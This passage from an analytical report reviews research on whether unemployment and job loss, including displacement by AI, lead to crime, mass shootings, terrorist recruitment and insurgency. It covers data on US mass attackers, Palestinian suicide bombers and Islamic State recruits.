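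The layoff studies show that losing a job causes some people to commit crimes. In Brazil these crimes included homicide, and the numbers of both first-time and repeat offenders rose. The average effect is modest. If losing a job made people 23 per cent more likely to become motivated attackers, and a tenth of the population lost their jobs, the number of motivated attackers would rise by only about 2 per cent.

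However, there is no good reason to assume that the 23 per cent figure applies to terrorism. In Brazil, robbery increased most, by 91 per cent, and many of the offences that increased without offering financial gain, such as failure to obey, take little planning. We would expect this pattern if strain and a shortage of money were the causes, and these are weak explanations for a planned attack.

The same evidence cannot rule out a much larger effect on a few people. Britto and colleagues matched 4.9 million laid-off men when they included smaller layoffs. At the invented rate of 2 motivated attackers per million, about 10 of these men would have been motivated to attack without any layoff. An effect as large as the one on homicide would raise that number to 13, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A tripling would raise it to about 29. Researchers might notice that, but only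 if most of these men acted and the courts recorded their crimes as terrorism.

The results on income and education also do not settle whether losing status leads to political violence. A highly educated man who loses his career may be no more likely than a labourer to rob someone, but more likely to join a movement that explains his loss and gives him someone to blame. Court records that group offences by type, and not by motive, cannot be used to test this.

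Finally, layoff studies can include only people who had a job. Displacement also covers people whom employers never hire, who may be the youngest and least settled. Rege and colleagues cite research by Bell, Bindler and Machin, which found that people who left school during a recession were significantly more likely to lead a life of crime than those who entered a strong job market.

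## Unemployment, job loss and mass shootings in the United States

Mass attacks are too rare to study by following laid-off workers, so researchers in the United States have mostly started with the attackers and looked back at their working lives. The most detailed account is the U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), which covers 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020 that each killed or injured at least three people in a public or semi-public place. The 180 attackers killed 513 people. Nearly all the attackers were men, and their average age was 34. Nearly all the attacks had a single attacker.

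About three-quarters of the attacks involved guns, which many Americans already own. Carrying out an attack therefore required little capability, and the number of attacks depended mainly on how many people wanted to carry one out. This makes the attackers useful evidence about motive, even though few were terrorists.

### What the attackers had lost

At the time of their attacks, 58 of the 180 attackers had a job and 37 did not. Public sources did not show whether the other 85 were employed. At least 53 had lost or left a job before attacking, 34 of them within five years of the attack and 8 within a month.

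Money trouble was more common. In the five years before their attacks, 100 attackers had suffered a financial setback such as an eviction, a bankruptcy or a loss of income. Work was rarely the only problem, or even the main one. In the same five years, 92 attackers had trouble with family or partners, and 58 had trouble at work. Of the 88 attacks in which grievances played a part, 46 involved a personal grievance, such as a feud with neighbours, 29 involved a domestic one, and only 18 involved a workplace one. Ideology, bias or political belief played a part in 32 attacks.

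The proportion of shooters who were out of work looks higher in deadlier shootings. For *The Economics of Mass Shootings*, Brodeur and Yousaf (2019) used FBI homicide records and news reports to compile 178 shootings between 2000 and 2015 in which at least four people died. About 45 per cent of the shooters were unemployed or outside the labour force, and about 40 per cent were in financial distress. The shooters were less likely than other American men to have finished high school. Men without a diploma are more often out of work whether or not they are violent, so some of the 45 per cent reflects differences in schooling.

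### One year's layoffs and one year's attackers

These figures don't measure the risk that a person who loses a job will become an attacker, because they leave out the people who lost jobs and attacked nobody. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million workers in an ordinary year, according to the Labor Department's survey of employers. The U.S. Secret Service (2020) counted 37 mass attackers in 2019.

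If all 37 attackers had lost their jobs in 2019, there would have been 37 attackers for 20 million layoffs, or about one in 540,000. The real rate is surely lower. In the five-year study, 34 of the 180 attackers (19 per cent) were known to have lost a job in the previous five years. The same share of 37 is seven people. Even if all seven had lost their jobs in 2019, there would have been one attacker for every 2.9 million layoffs.

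A tiny risk can still be higher than it would have been without the job loss. To find the relative risk, we need the share of attackers who had lost a job, a, and the share of similar people in the general population who had, p. Because attackers are so rare, the relative risk is approximately:

[a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)]

If 19 per cent of attackers had lost a job in the past five years, the relative risk depends only on the share of similar men who had also lost one. If that share was 10 per cent, the relative risk would be 2.1. If it was 19 per cent, the relative risk would be 1, meaning no added risk. If it was 30 per cent, the relative risk would be about 0.5, and attackers would have lost jobs less often than similar men. The Secret Service study had no comparison group, so it does not provide this share. It also counted resignations as job losses, and a large share of men in their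 twenties and thirties leave at least one job in five years.

The month before the attack is more informative, because few people leave a job in any given month. Eight attackers, or 4.4 per cent, had left a job in that month. Twenty million layoffs a year is about 1.7 million a month, or 0.7 per cent of roughly 250 million adults, which gives a relative risk of about 7. Including resignations raises the monthly figure to about 2.2 per cent and lowers the relative risk to about 2.

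This range of 2 to 7 is rough. Accounting for the fact that young men change jobs more often than other adults would lower it, and including the attackers' job losses that reporters must have missed would raise it. The range also doesn't measure the effect of job loss. Of the three attackers whose employment ended on the day of the attack, one was a security guard who resigned hours before he attacked a church, and he may have resigned because he had already decided to attack. Nearly two-thirds of the attackers had a criminal history, 41 per cent had a history of domestic violence and 58 per cent had shown symptoms of mental illness. Any of these could explain both the job loss and the attack.

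The same figures give a rough upper limit on how much job loss contributes. If it had caused every attack by someone known to have lost a job in the previous five years, it would account for 19 per cent of attackers, or about seven a year. Doubling the number of people who lose their jobs would then add about seven attackers a year to the present 36. Unrecorded job losses would raise this limit, perhaps by a lot, since the employment of nearly half the attackers is unknown. The estimate also leaves out people who were never hired, and people who kept their jobs but were angry about what had happened to others.

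### Attacks at work and attacks on strangers

Job loss is most clearly connected to workplace attacks. Brodeur and Yousaf found that about 70 per cent of workplace shooters were in financial distress, compared with 18 per cent of school shooters. They say this is consistent with anecdotal evidence that many workplace shooters had just lost their jobs or were about to. In February 2019 a man killed five people at his workplace after managers told him he would be dismissed.

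Yet most of the people who attacked a current or former workplace still worked there. The U.S. Secret Service found that current or former employees of the site carried out 22 of the 173 attacks, and current employees carried out 17 of those 22. Some were facing dismissal, but others had quarrels with colleagues or problems unrelated to work. Former employees carried out the other five attacks over five years, which is very few given how many people leave a job in that time.

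One of the five was a doctor who opened fire in 2017 at a hospital where he used to work. He had resigned to avoid being dismissed for harassing and threatening behaviour, and had warned that he would come back and shoot people. Nine days before the attack, a different employer dismissed him for not coming to work. If an AI system replaced a whole department, many of the people who lost their jobs would never have threatened anyone, so cases like this one are a poor guide to how they would behave. Sabotage by dismissed staff is a separate subject because it depends more on access and technical knowledge.

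Attacks on strangers were much more common. In 118 of the 173 attacks, the attacker had no particular person in mind, and in 92 the attacker had no known connection with the place. Losing a job may contribute to these attacks by causing debt and strain, without making the employer a target. In October 2016 a man killed five strangers on a motorway after three years of growing worry about money. Debt collectors had been calling for days, and he had received a foreclosure notice. But money was not his only problem, and many people with the same problems harm nobody.

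Attacks on workplaces and attacks on strangers also overlap. Of the 55 attacks aimed at specific people, 45 also harmed at least one person at random. A grievance against one manager can therefore lead to harm to people who had nothing to do with it.

### Unemployment and gun violence at schools

In *Economic insecurity and the rise in gun violence at US schools*, Pah, Hagan and colleagues (2017) examined whether shootings at schools, colleges and universities became more frequent when unemployment rose, using data from 1990 to 2013. Existing lists of shootings disagreed on whether the trend was rising or falling, so the researchers merged six of them. They kept only events in which someone fired a gun on a campus, even by accident, and students or staff were involved as shooters, victims or bystanders. Three people judged each event separately, and at least two had to agree to include it.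 The final list had 381 events, or about 1.3 a month.

Most of these events were not mass shootings. The shooter typically meant to harm one or two particular people, and the average event caused one death. Only 6.3 per cent of the events, about 24, killed three or more people.

Pah and colleagues then fitted a standard model for counts of rare events:

expected shootings in a month = e^(β₀ + β₁u + β₂s)

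In this model, u is the unemployment rate and s marks the summer months, when schools are mostly empty. The researchers estimated the three β values from the data. A positive β₁ means that each extra percentage point of unemployment raises the expected number of shootings by the same proportion. The estimate was positive, and a link that strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times if the model's assumptions held. The model explained little of the variation from month to month, but counts this small vary mostly by chance. The researchers calculated that the model explained 53 per cent of the variation that a perfect link with unemployment could have explained.

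They repeated the comparison for regions and for the six cities with the most events. For each area they rescaled unemployment so that 0 was its lowest level in the period and 1 its highest.

| Level | Months compared | Average unemployment in months with more shootings | In the other months |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Two or more shootings, against one or none | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Seven regions | Any shooting, against none | 0.41 | 0.37 |
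| Six cities | Any shooting, against none | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The differences were statistically significant at all three levels but small. The national gap was only about half a percentage point, in a period when national unemployment ranged from about 4 to 10 per cent. Home foreclosures and low consumer confidence were also associated with more shootings overall and at colleges. At schools below college level, only unemployment was strongly linked to shootings.

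Pah and colleagues suggest that young people turn to violence partly because education no longer seems to lead to a decent job. This is close to what Gurr called relative deprivation, and it would matter for people who never get hired because of AI. As evidence, they note that shootings in the early wave, from 1992 to 1994, were more often at schools, while those from 2007 to 2013 were largely at colleges, which had become the main route into good work. But they had no information on whether the shooters were worried about finding jobs. In Brodeur and Yousaf's data, only a quarter of those who carried out the deadlier school attacks were unemployed or outside the labour force, and many school attackers are too young to be looking for full-time work.

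Timing is a bigger weakness. The study contains only two periods of frequent shootings, and anything else that was high in both would produce the same correlation. The regions and cities are not independent checks, because their unemployment rose and fell largely with the national rate. College shootings had also become more frequent by November 2005, when unemployment was about 5 per cent and the recession was still about two years away. Foreclosures fitted the college shootings better than unemployment did, perhaps because foreclosures began to rise earlier.

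### Later tests

The finding has not held up well. Brodeur and Yousaf report that the economist Evi Pappa and colleagues re-examined it in a 2019 reply to the journal and concluded that omitted variables probably explained the link. Later events also count against it. Pah and colleagues expected that, as the economy improved, shootings would fall at colleges and stay fairly stable at schools. But federal figures in *Demographic differences in perceived effectiveness for policies to prevent school shootings* show that shootings on school grounds nearly tripled between 2019 and 2022 and reached a record 346 in 2023, when unemployment was below 4 per cent. A surge in gun purchases from 2020 may have contributed, so unemployment could still have some effect, but it clearly wasn't the main cause.

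*Sentimental Business Cycles* (Lagerborg, Pappa and Ravn, 2021) found no correlation between recessions and the deadliest mass shootings. It combined three databases, including one from the Violence Project, a non-profit research centre, and identified 42 public shootings between 1965 and 2018 that killed at least seven people. Such shootings became far more frequent in the last three years of that period, while unemployment was falling. But the test is weak. Recessions took up about an eighth of the period, so chance alone would put about five of the 42 shootings in a recession, and a 50 per cent increase would add only two or three more. Unemployment also stays high long after a recession officially ends.

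Mass shootings can themselves damage the economy, which is another reason not to assume that a correlation between unemployment and shootings means unemployment causes them. Brodeur and Yousaf compared counties where a gunman killed at least four people with counties where a similar attack killed fewer. The deadlier attacks reduced the number of jobs in the county by about 1.8 per cent. Lagerborg and colleagues found that the loss of consumer confidence after large shootings raised national unemployment for more than a year.

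When the world oil price rises, oil-producing states grow richer for reasons unrelated to local violence, so researchers can use these windfalls to test whether economic conditions affect mass shootings. *Identifying Economic Causes of Mass Shootings* (Brueckner and Yousaf, 2024) found that the windfalls led to significantly fewer mass shootings and fewer casualties. This is the best evidence that economic conditions have some causal effect. It does not isolate the effect of job loss, because an oil boom also raises the incomes of people who already have work and gives state governments more to spend on police and health care.

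Inequality may matter as well as income. *Income inequality and mass shootings in the United States* (Kwon and Cabrera, 2019) followed 3,144 counties from 1990 to 2015. When inequality in a county grew by one standard deviation, its rate of shootings with at least three victims was 43 per cent higher. An earlier study of the same counties, *Income Inequality, Household Income, and Mass Shooting in the United States* (Cabrera and Kwon, 2018), found that inequality and household income predicted shootings more strongly in combination than separately, and linked this to relative deprivation. Both studies use area averages, so they have the same weakness as the German figures on right-wing crime.

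### The unemployment of 2020

In the spring of 2020, US unemployment rose from under 4 per cent to nearly 15 per cent. The U.S. Secret Service recorded 40 mass attacks that year, the most in its five-year study, compared with an average of 33 in the previous four years. Random variation could easily produce a difference of seven, and there had been 38 attacks in 2017, when unemployment was low. Three of the attacks in 2020 involved a workplace grievance, which is within the range of two to six in the earlier years. However, less information was available about the 2020 attackers, and the motive was unknown in nearly a quarter of cases.

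The pandemic makes 2020 a poor test of whether job losses lead to mass shootings. Schools, offices and restaurants closed, which removed many possible targets, while Americans bought guns in unusually large numbers. Many people who lost work expected to be called back, so they had less reason to think the loss was permanent. The federal government also added large payments to ordinary unemployment benefits. If cash reduces violence after a layoff, as it seemed to in Brazil, these payments could have prevented violence that would follow a wave of job losses without them.

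## Unemployment and the skill of Palestinian suicide bombers, 2000 to 2006

Most of the American mass attackers acted alone, but terrorist organisations recruit people, train them and turn some away, so job losses could affect the organisations' violence differently. Economists began studying how economic conditions affect terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when George W. Bush and other leaders linked terrorism to poverty. Most of their studies found that poor economic conditions do not predict the number of attacks. Research on Palestinian suicide bombers suggests that unemployment may instead affect how capable the attackers are.

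### Poverty and the number of attacks

Krueger and Malečková (2003), in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, compared 129 dead fighters of the Lebanese group Hezbollah with other Lebanese aged 15 to 38. Of the fighters, 28 per cent were poor, compared with 33 per cent of the population, and 47 per cent had reached secondary school or beyond, compared with 38 per cent. The poverty figure is uncertain because only 50 of the fighters' published biographies gave enough detail to judge whether they were poor. In a December 2001 opinion poll, unemployed Palestinians were also less likely to support armed attacks on Israeli targets (74 per cent) than merchants, farmers and professionals were (87 per cent).

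The timing of the two Palestinian uprisings against Israeli occupation doesn't show a consistent link to the economy either. Before the first, which began in December 1987, the number of educated Palestinians had grown much faster than the demand for their labour. Graduates' real wages fell by about 30 per cent between 1985 and 1988, while the least educated workers earned slightly more than before. The second uprising began in September 2000, after the economy had been improving for several years. Unemployment had fallen from 49 per cent in March 1996 to 17 per cent in the spring of 2000, and more Palestinians expected the economy to improve than to get worse.

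Comparisons between countries have also found little link between economic conditions and terrorism. *Rooted in Poverty?* (Piazza, 2006) examined 96 countries between 1986 and 2002 and found that neither unemployment nor any of five other economic measures predicted the number of terrorist incidents or casualties. However, Piazza assigned each attack to the country where it happened, so the results reveal little about conditions where foreign attackers grew up. Krueger and Malečková instead assigned attacks to the perpetrators' home countries, and found that poor countries produced no more international terrorism than rich ones with similar civil liberties.

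Terrorism can also make a country poorer, which complicates these comparisons. Abadie (2004) dealt with this in *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* by using geography as an instrument, much as Caprettini and Voth used soil. Countries with much of their land far from the sea tend to be poorer, and Abadie assumed that this distance affects terrorism only through income. Abadie adjusted for political freedom, linguistic divisions and terrain, and found that income had no significant effect on the risk of terrorism in 186 countries. The test is limited because distance from the sea was a fairly weak predictor of income and the risk scores were a rating agency's judgements.

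Bradley, Coyne and Hall conclude in *The Political Economy of Terrorism, Counterterrorism, and the War on Terror* that attempts to find universal economic causes of terrorism have largely failed once researchers account for politics and institutions. But most of this research compares rich and poor, and a person who has just lost a good job may not be poor. Studies of known attackers are also limited because they describe only the people organisations chose, not everyone who volunteered.

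### How a slump could change who attacks

Palestinian armed groups turned volunteers away. Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker, interviewed nearly 250 militants and their associates between 1996 and 1999. A leader of Hamas, the Islamist movement, complained to her of "hordes of young men who beat on our doors". The groups generally rejected volunteers for suicide missions who were under 18, were their family's only earner, or were married with family responsibilities.

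*The Quality of Terror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2005) models this kind of selection. In the model, each potential recruit compares ordinary work with what they believe they would gain by joining the group. Able and educated people can earn more, so they are less likely to volunteer. The organisation then picks the most able volunteers. A slump worsens everyone's job prospects, so more people volunteer, including some able people who would otherwise have had good jobs, and the organisation can be more selective.

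In an invented example, a district has 1,000 people who sympathise with an armed group, and 100 of them are skilled. Each sympathiser puts a value on fighting, measured in the same units as wages, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Sympathisers volunteer if that value is higher than their wage. In good times, unskilled people earn 80 and skilled people earn 98. A slump cuts these wages to 70 and 92. The group wants ten attackers and takes skilled volunteers first.

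| | Good times | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled volunteers | 180 | 270 |
| Skilled volunteers | 2 | 8 |
| Attackers the group uses | 10 | 10 |
| Skilled people among them | 2 | 8 |

The number of volunteers rises by about half and the number of attackers stays the same, but the skilled share of attackers rises from 20 to 80 per cent. The example also shows how attackers can be better educated than the population even if educated people are the least likely to volunteer. In good times, about one in 90 volunteers is skilled, compared with one in five attackers. A researcher who compared the attackers with the other sympathisers would wrongly conclude that skill makes people more willing to attack.

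The number of attackers stays fixed only because the group has more volunteers than it can use. If it wanted 300 attackers, it would accept every volunteer, and the slump would raise the number of attackers from 182 to 278. Bueno de Mesquita's model is therefore compatible with recessions leading to more terrorism. Economists who later tested the model made the stronger claim that a slump changes the quality of attackers but not the number of attacks.

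Groups can also change their tactics. Bueno de Mesquita's *Rebel Tactics* (2013) presents a later model in which rebel leaders choose between conventional fighting, which needs many recruits, irregular tactics, which need fewer, and giving up. In this model, better opportunities outside the conflict can increase or reduce irregular violence. A group that loses some of its recruits may turn from conventional fighting to terrorism, while one that loses most of them may give up.

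### The evidence from 157 attackers

Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor tested the idea in *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (2012), using Israeli security records. The records covered all 157 Palestinians known to have carried out or attempted a suicide attack between September 2000 and December 2006, including those whom Israeli forces caught.

The three economists used three signs of a more capable attacker: some higher education, an age over 20, and earlier involvement in terrorism. They measured a target's importance by whether it was in a city of more than 50,000 people or in a district capital. They compared each attacker with conditions in his or her home district in the previous quarter, using a large survey of Palestinian workers.

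Benmelech and colleagues counted everyone without work as unemployed, including people who were not looking for any. Unemployment by this definition averaged 59 per cent. A narrower measure for males aged 15 to 35, the group to which 139 of the attackers belonged, averaged 37 per cent. They report similar results with the standard definition of unemployment.

The main estimates adjust for each district's population, its average age and schooling, the share of people in refugee camps, and the number of Palestinians whom Israeli forces had killed there. They also allow for differences between years and between the West Bank and Gaza. They do not adjust for curfews, because the curfew data began only in May 2002 and including them cut the sample roughly in half.

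| Characteristic | Share of all attackers | Change with 1 point more unemployment | Change with 5 points more (about one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some higher education | 20% | +1.4 points | +7 points |
| Earlier involvement in terrorism | 12% | +0.8 points | +4 points |
| Over 20 years old | 52% | +0.6 points | +3 points |

Higher unemployment raised the share of attackers with some college education by about a third, but in a group of 157 that is roughly ten more people. An increase of one standard deviation in unemployment also made an attacker about 18 per cent more likely to target a large city. The link between unemployment and attacks on district capitals was inconsistent.

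Benmelech and colleagues found that unemployment had no consistent effect on the number of casualties. In one of the main estimates, attackers from districts with high unemployment were more likely to fail, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. They argue that an indirect effect is still likely, because earlier work by two of them found that more capable attackers killed more people and failed less often when groups sent them to important targets. However, that work used an earlier version of the same records, so it is not independent support.

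Benmelech and colleagues also looked at the number of attacks from each district in each quarter. Attacks were more common when unemployment was high, but the relationship disappeared when they adjusted for the year. Unemployment and violence were both high in the same years, possibly for other reasons. They conclude that economic conditions had no consistent effect on how often attacks occurred.

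That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. In the adjusted estimate for the same quarter, unemployment one standard deviation higher is associated with about 15 per cent more attacks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 15 per cent to a rise of 54 per cent. Using the previous quarter's unemployment gives an interval from a fall of 34 per cent to a rise of 26 per cent. Neither estimate rules out a 25 per cent increase in attacks, which would matter a great deal.

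### Why unemployment might have mattered

Benmelech and colleagues suggest that unemployment could have made recruitment easier even if recruits did not weigh up lost wages, because unemployed people spend more time with friends in places such as mosques, where recruiters can meet them. This explanation would be closer to the loss of daily structure and company than to opportunity cost. It would also explain why experienced and educated men, who are usually busy, became easier to recruit in a slump.

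Money for the bombers' families is another possible motive. Hassan reports that sponsoring groups usually paid families between $3,000 and $5,000, and many people alleged that Saddam Hussein raised the payment to $25,000 in 2002. Krueger and Malečková report no sign that suicide attacks declined shortly after his government fell, so the larger payments probably made little difference.

Services may have mattered more than cash. The share of attackers from Hamas, which ran schools and provided welfare and medical care, rose with unemployment. The share from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which was also religious but offered no services, fell. Benmelech and colleagues argue that people with little else to rely on value membership of a group like Hamas more and will sacrifice more for it. The estimates for the separate groups are imprecise, but the contrast suggests that shared religion was not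 the main reason for the rise in Hamas's share. The contrast also gives governments a reason to provide welfare themselves, since aid that passes through a violent organisation can strengthen that organisation's hold on the people who receive it.

### Reasons for caution

The attacks also caused unemployment. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor found in *The Economic Cost of Harboring Terrorism* that a successful suicide attack raised unemployment in the attacker's home district by 5.3 per cent and reduced the number of Palestinians working in Israel by 6.7 per cent. These effects lasted at least six months.

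Measuring unemployment only one quarter before each attack weakens the study of attackers' skill. For example, a district might produce an attacker in the spring, still have high unemployment in the summer, and produce a second attacker in the autumn. The first attack may have caused the unemployment, and the second attacker may be older and more experienced because the local organisation has been fighting for longer. Adjusting for Palestinian deaths removes some of this problem, but probably not all of it.

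The sample is also small, and nearly half of the attackers came from two of the 16 districts, Nablus and Jenin. There were too few attackers to compare each district only with itself at other times, so lasting differences between districts could explain some of the result. For example, a district with both high unemployment and a large university might send more educated attackers for reasons unrelated to the job market. Some estimates also changed a good deal between versions of the analysis. The link between unemployment and age was positive in the main version but disappeared in the version limited to the shorter period with curfew data.

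Another problem is that the broad measure of unemployment counts students as people without work. If young people enrol in college when jobs are scarce, this measure stays high and more potential recruits have some higher education. Attackers would then be more educated even if the organisations did not select among recruits. The adjustment for average schooling helps, but it covers the whole adult population and could miss a change among people in their early twenties.

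Finally, the setting was an occupation in which armed groups had wide public support. Israeli closures and curfews put many Palestinians out of work, so they blamed their lost income on the same enemy the groups were fighting. Workers replaced by software may blame their employer, the software company, the government or nobody, and few of them will know someone who recruits for an armed group.

The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that unemployment gave Palestinian groups more capable attackers. The theory makes sense, the groups had more volunteers than they needed, and three measures of capability moved in the expected direction. However, the evidence comes from one study of 157 people, and its results on casualties conflict.

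### Unemployment and insurgency in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines

The opportunity cost theory should apply best to insurgencies, which need large numbers of ordinary fighters and compete with employers for young men. Many aid programmes in war zones depend on the idea that jobs keep men out of an insurgency. If they do, places with more unemployment should have more attacks on government and allied forces. Berman, Callen and colleagues (2009) tested this prediction in *Do Working Men Rebel?* by comparing local unemployment surveys with records of insurgent violence in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines.

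In all three conflicts, places with higher unemployment tended to have less violence. Berman and colleagues say the data "emphatically reject" the positive link between unemployment and violence that the opportunity-cost theory predicts.

They considered several explanations. Insurgents may live off the local economy, for instance through extortion, and so have more to fight over where business is good. Governments may find it cheaper to buy information about insurgents where people are poor. Security measures can also produce the correlation by themselves. Checkpoints make attacks harder, but they also stop goods and workers from moving, so violence falls while unemployment rises.

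These findings do not prove that unemployment keeps men peaceful. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2012), the authors caution that insurgents may still attract unemployed men while other forces hide the effect. The study is good evidence that creating jobs in a war zone will not reliably reduce attacks. It is weaker evidence about how losing a job affects an individual, because it compares places rather than people.

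The insurgencies also had different needs from the Palestinian groups. An insurgent group short of fighters should carry out more attacks when unemployment brings it recruits, whereas a group with more volunteers than it needs should become more selective. The three conflicts do not support the first prediction, and Berman and colleagues did not set out to test the second.

### Attackers whom nobody selects

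No organisation screens lone attackers or limits the number of attacks they make. In the invented district, all 182 volunteers could try in good times and all 278 in the slump. Attempts would rise by about half, and nearly all of the additional attackers would be unskilled. The argument that a slump changes the quality of terrorism but not its quantity therefore fails for people who act alone. If losing work makes them more willing to attack, there should be more attacks.

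Hate crimes are the closest evidence on whether unemployment makes more people want to carry out attacks, because organised groups do not select most of the offenders. Krueger and Malečková describe a study of New York City from 1987 to 1995 in which the monthly number of hate crimes against black, Jewish, Asian and gay people was unrelated to unemployment. They also cite research by Krueger and Jörn-Steffen Pischke that found no link between unemployment and violence against foreigners in 543 German counties in the early 1990s, after accounting for whether a county was in the former East or West.

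This casts more doubt on the link Zweimüller and colleagues found between unemployment and right-wing crime in the German states. However, hate crimes include vandalism and harassment as well as assault, and these studies also rely on area averages. People can accept a false link between violence and the economy for decades, as they did with lynchings in the American South. In the 1930s, a researcher found that lynchings had been more common when cotton prices were low, and this finding supported theories of economic frustration. Later researchers showed that the correlation came from two unrelated long-term trends, and that lynchings had not increased during the Great Depression.

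The difficulty of an attack can screen out some of the people an organisation would otherwise have to reject. Suppose that only skilled people can complete a certain kind of attack. In the invented district, the number of people both willing and able to carry it out would quadruple, from two to eight, although the number of volunteers rose by only half. This would happen without any selection by recruiters, because the fall in skilled wages brings in people who previously had too much to lose.

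For attacks that require expertise, the job prospects of skilled people could therefore matter more than the general unemployment rate. They would matter less if AI systems could supply the expertise. The figures in the example are invented and are based on the assumption that wages influence the decision to attack, which neither the Palestinian study nor the research on insurgencies has shown.

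## Islamic State recruits, engineers in Islamist groups and lost status

The study of Palestinian suicide bombers covered only 157 attackers. Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, attracted thousands of foreign recruits and recorded their details on arrival. A defector later leaked forms on 4,604 men to journalists. The forms cover about 31 per cent of the foreign fighters who reached Syria or Iraq in 2013 and 2014, and earlier researchers had matched 98 per cent of them to US Defense Department data.

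*Transnational Terrorist Recruitment* (Brockmeyer, Joubert and colleagues, 2021) used the entry forms of 3,965 men from 61 countries who joined Islamic State to test whether unemployment at home was linked to joining. The largest group came from Saudi Arabia (731), followed by Tunisia (609), Morocco (275) and Turkey (209). Relative to its Muslim population, Tunisia had about 20 times as many recruits as Turkey.

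The recruits were better educated than the average worker in most of their home countries. About 31 per cent had been to university and another 52 per cent had a secondary education. Only 27 per cent had been students, retired, jobless or living off crime. Of the roughly 1,000 men whose forms recorded the role they wanted, 39 per cent asked to be suicide fighters.

### Unemployment and distance from Syria

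Countries differ in too many ways for a simple comparison of their unemployment rates to be convincing. Brockmeyer and colleagues therefore split each country's recruits into three groups by education (primary or less, secondary, and university) and matched each group to the unemployment rate of people in that country with the same education. Leaving aside an adjustment for the size of each group's labour force, their model was:

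ln(recruits) = country + education level + β × unemployment

The country term accounts for anything that affects all of a country's people alike, such as its politics or religion, and the education term does the same for each level of schooling. The analysis then tests whether more of a country's recruits than expected came from the groups with the worst job prospects. In Egypt and Saudi Arabia, for example, unemployment was higher among the better educated, and recruits from those countries were relatively more educated. In Azerbaijan and Kuwait, both patterns were reversed.

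Brockmeyer and colleagues found no link between unemployment and recruitment when they analyzed all the countries together. They found one only when they grouped the countries by distance.

| Distance from Syria or Iraq | Change in recruits with 1 point more unemployment |
|---|---|
| Nearest quarter of countries (up to about 1,050 miles) | About 16% more |
| Middle half | No clear change |
| Farthest quarter (over about 2,500 miles) | About 21% fewer |

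Unemployment in the nearest countries averaged 9.6 per cent. If its link to recruitment there was causal, a rate one percentage point lower would have meant about 1,200 fewer recruits from those countries over two years, out of roughly 7,500.

Brockmeyer and colleagues think the pattern reflects the cost of the journey. Unemployment gives people more grievances and less to lose, but it also leaves them without the money to travel. Many recruits paid their own way, some by selling everything they owned. The results were similar when the researchers used the price of a flight instead of distance. Distance also predicted the pattern better than national income, the Muslim share of the population or a range of political measures.

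The result is less certain than the table suggests. The nearest group contains only 13 countries with usable data, and Tunisia, the second-largest source of recruits, falls in the middle half, where unemployment made no clear difference. *Unemployment and Violent Extremism* (Abdel Jelil, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018), an earlier draft by the same five economists, also found a positive link near Syria, but that link disappeared with distance rather than turning negative. The later version treats its findings as correlations because some other difference between education groups could affect both unemployment and recruitment.

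Neither version can separate opportunity cost from grievance. Abdel Jelil and colleagues thought grievance fitted better, because Islamic State's wages were reportedly low.

If the travel explanation is right, unemployment raised the number of people who wanted to join (M) and lowered the share who could afford to (C). A person who plans an attack at home doesn't need air fare, so the nearest countries are the better guide to domestic terrorism. They are still an imperfect guide, because deciding to move to a territory with an army and a government is different from deciding to plan an attack alone.

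### Why another study found no economic cause

*What Explains the Flow of Foreign Fighters to ISIS?* (Benmelech and Klor, 2018), by two of the economists behind the Palestinian study, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that richer countries sent more fighters, after adjusting for the size of their Muslim populations. The estimates of fighters from each country came from the Soufan Group, a security consultancy. Finland sent the most relative to its Muslim population, though only 70 of its roughly 44,000 Muslims went. India, Indonesia and Pakistan, with more than 560 million Muslims between them, sent fewer than 800.

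Benmelech and Klor conclude that poor economic conditions do not drive people to join Islamic State. They point instead to ideology and to the difficulty Muslim immigrants and their children have fitting into homogeneous Western societies. They measured neither directly, and infer the difficulty of fitting in from the finding that countries with less ethnic diversity sent more fighters.

Their own estimates for unemployment fit this conclusion poorly. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with roughly 7 to 12 per cent more fighters. This link came entirely from countries where at least a third of the population was Muslim, and it was weaker among countries that had sent at least one fighter.

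The two studies differ mainly in what they compare. When Brockmeyer and colleagues added up their records by country, they got much the same results as Benmelech and Klor, so the data do not explain the difference. A rich country can contain many people who cannot find work, and the national average in Finland or Belgium is a poor guide to the prospects of a small Muslim minority. Benmelech and Klor cite a study of 14 European Union countries by the economist Philip Verwimp, which found more foreign fighters where the employment gap between immigrants and natives was wider. Wealth may also have helped people pay for the journey.

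Benmelech and Klor's study is good evidence against the idea that poor countries produce the most recruits, which agrees with the earlier research on poverty and terrorism. It is not evidence that unemployment is irrelevant.

### Engineers in Islamist groups

If disappointed expectations matter more than poverty, the effect should be strongest among people who trained hard for careers they did not get. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog examine such a group in their book *Engineers of Jihad*. They collected the biographies of 497 violent Islamists from Muslim countries, of whom 231 had some higher education. They could identify the subject studied for 207, and 93 of these (45 per cent) had studied engineering, according to an extract in Marginal Revolution's blog post about the book, *Engineers of Jihad* (2016). Islamic studies was the next most common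 subject, with 38.

Gambetta and Hertog estimate that engineers made up about 18 per cent of male students in the countries these men came from. The odds that a graduate in the sample was an engineer were between three and four times what that share would predict. Still, the 93 engineers in the sample, spread over several decades, are a tiny share of the engineers in the Muslim world.

A need for bomb-makers is not a good explanation for why engineers are over-represented in Islamist groups. Armed groups do choose among volunteers, as the Palestinian organisations did. But Gambetta and Hertog told Good Authority, a political science website, that only 15 per cent of the engineers whose role they could identify were bomb-makers, and that engineers were no more likely than other graduates to have technical jobs. Recruitment through friends is not a good explanation either. One early member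 could have brought in classmates, but engineers were over-represented in groups that formed separately in many countries.

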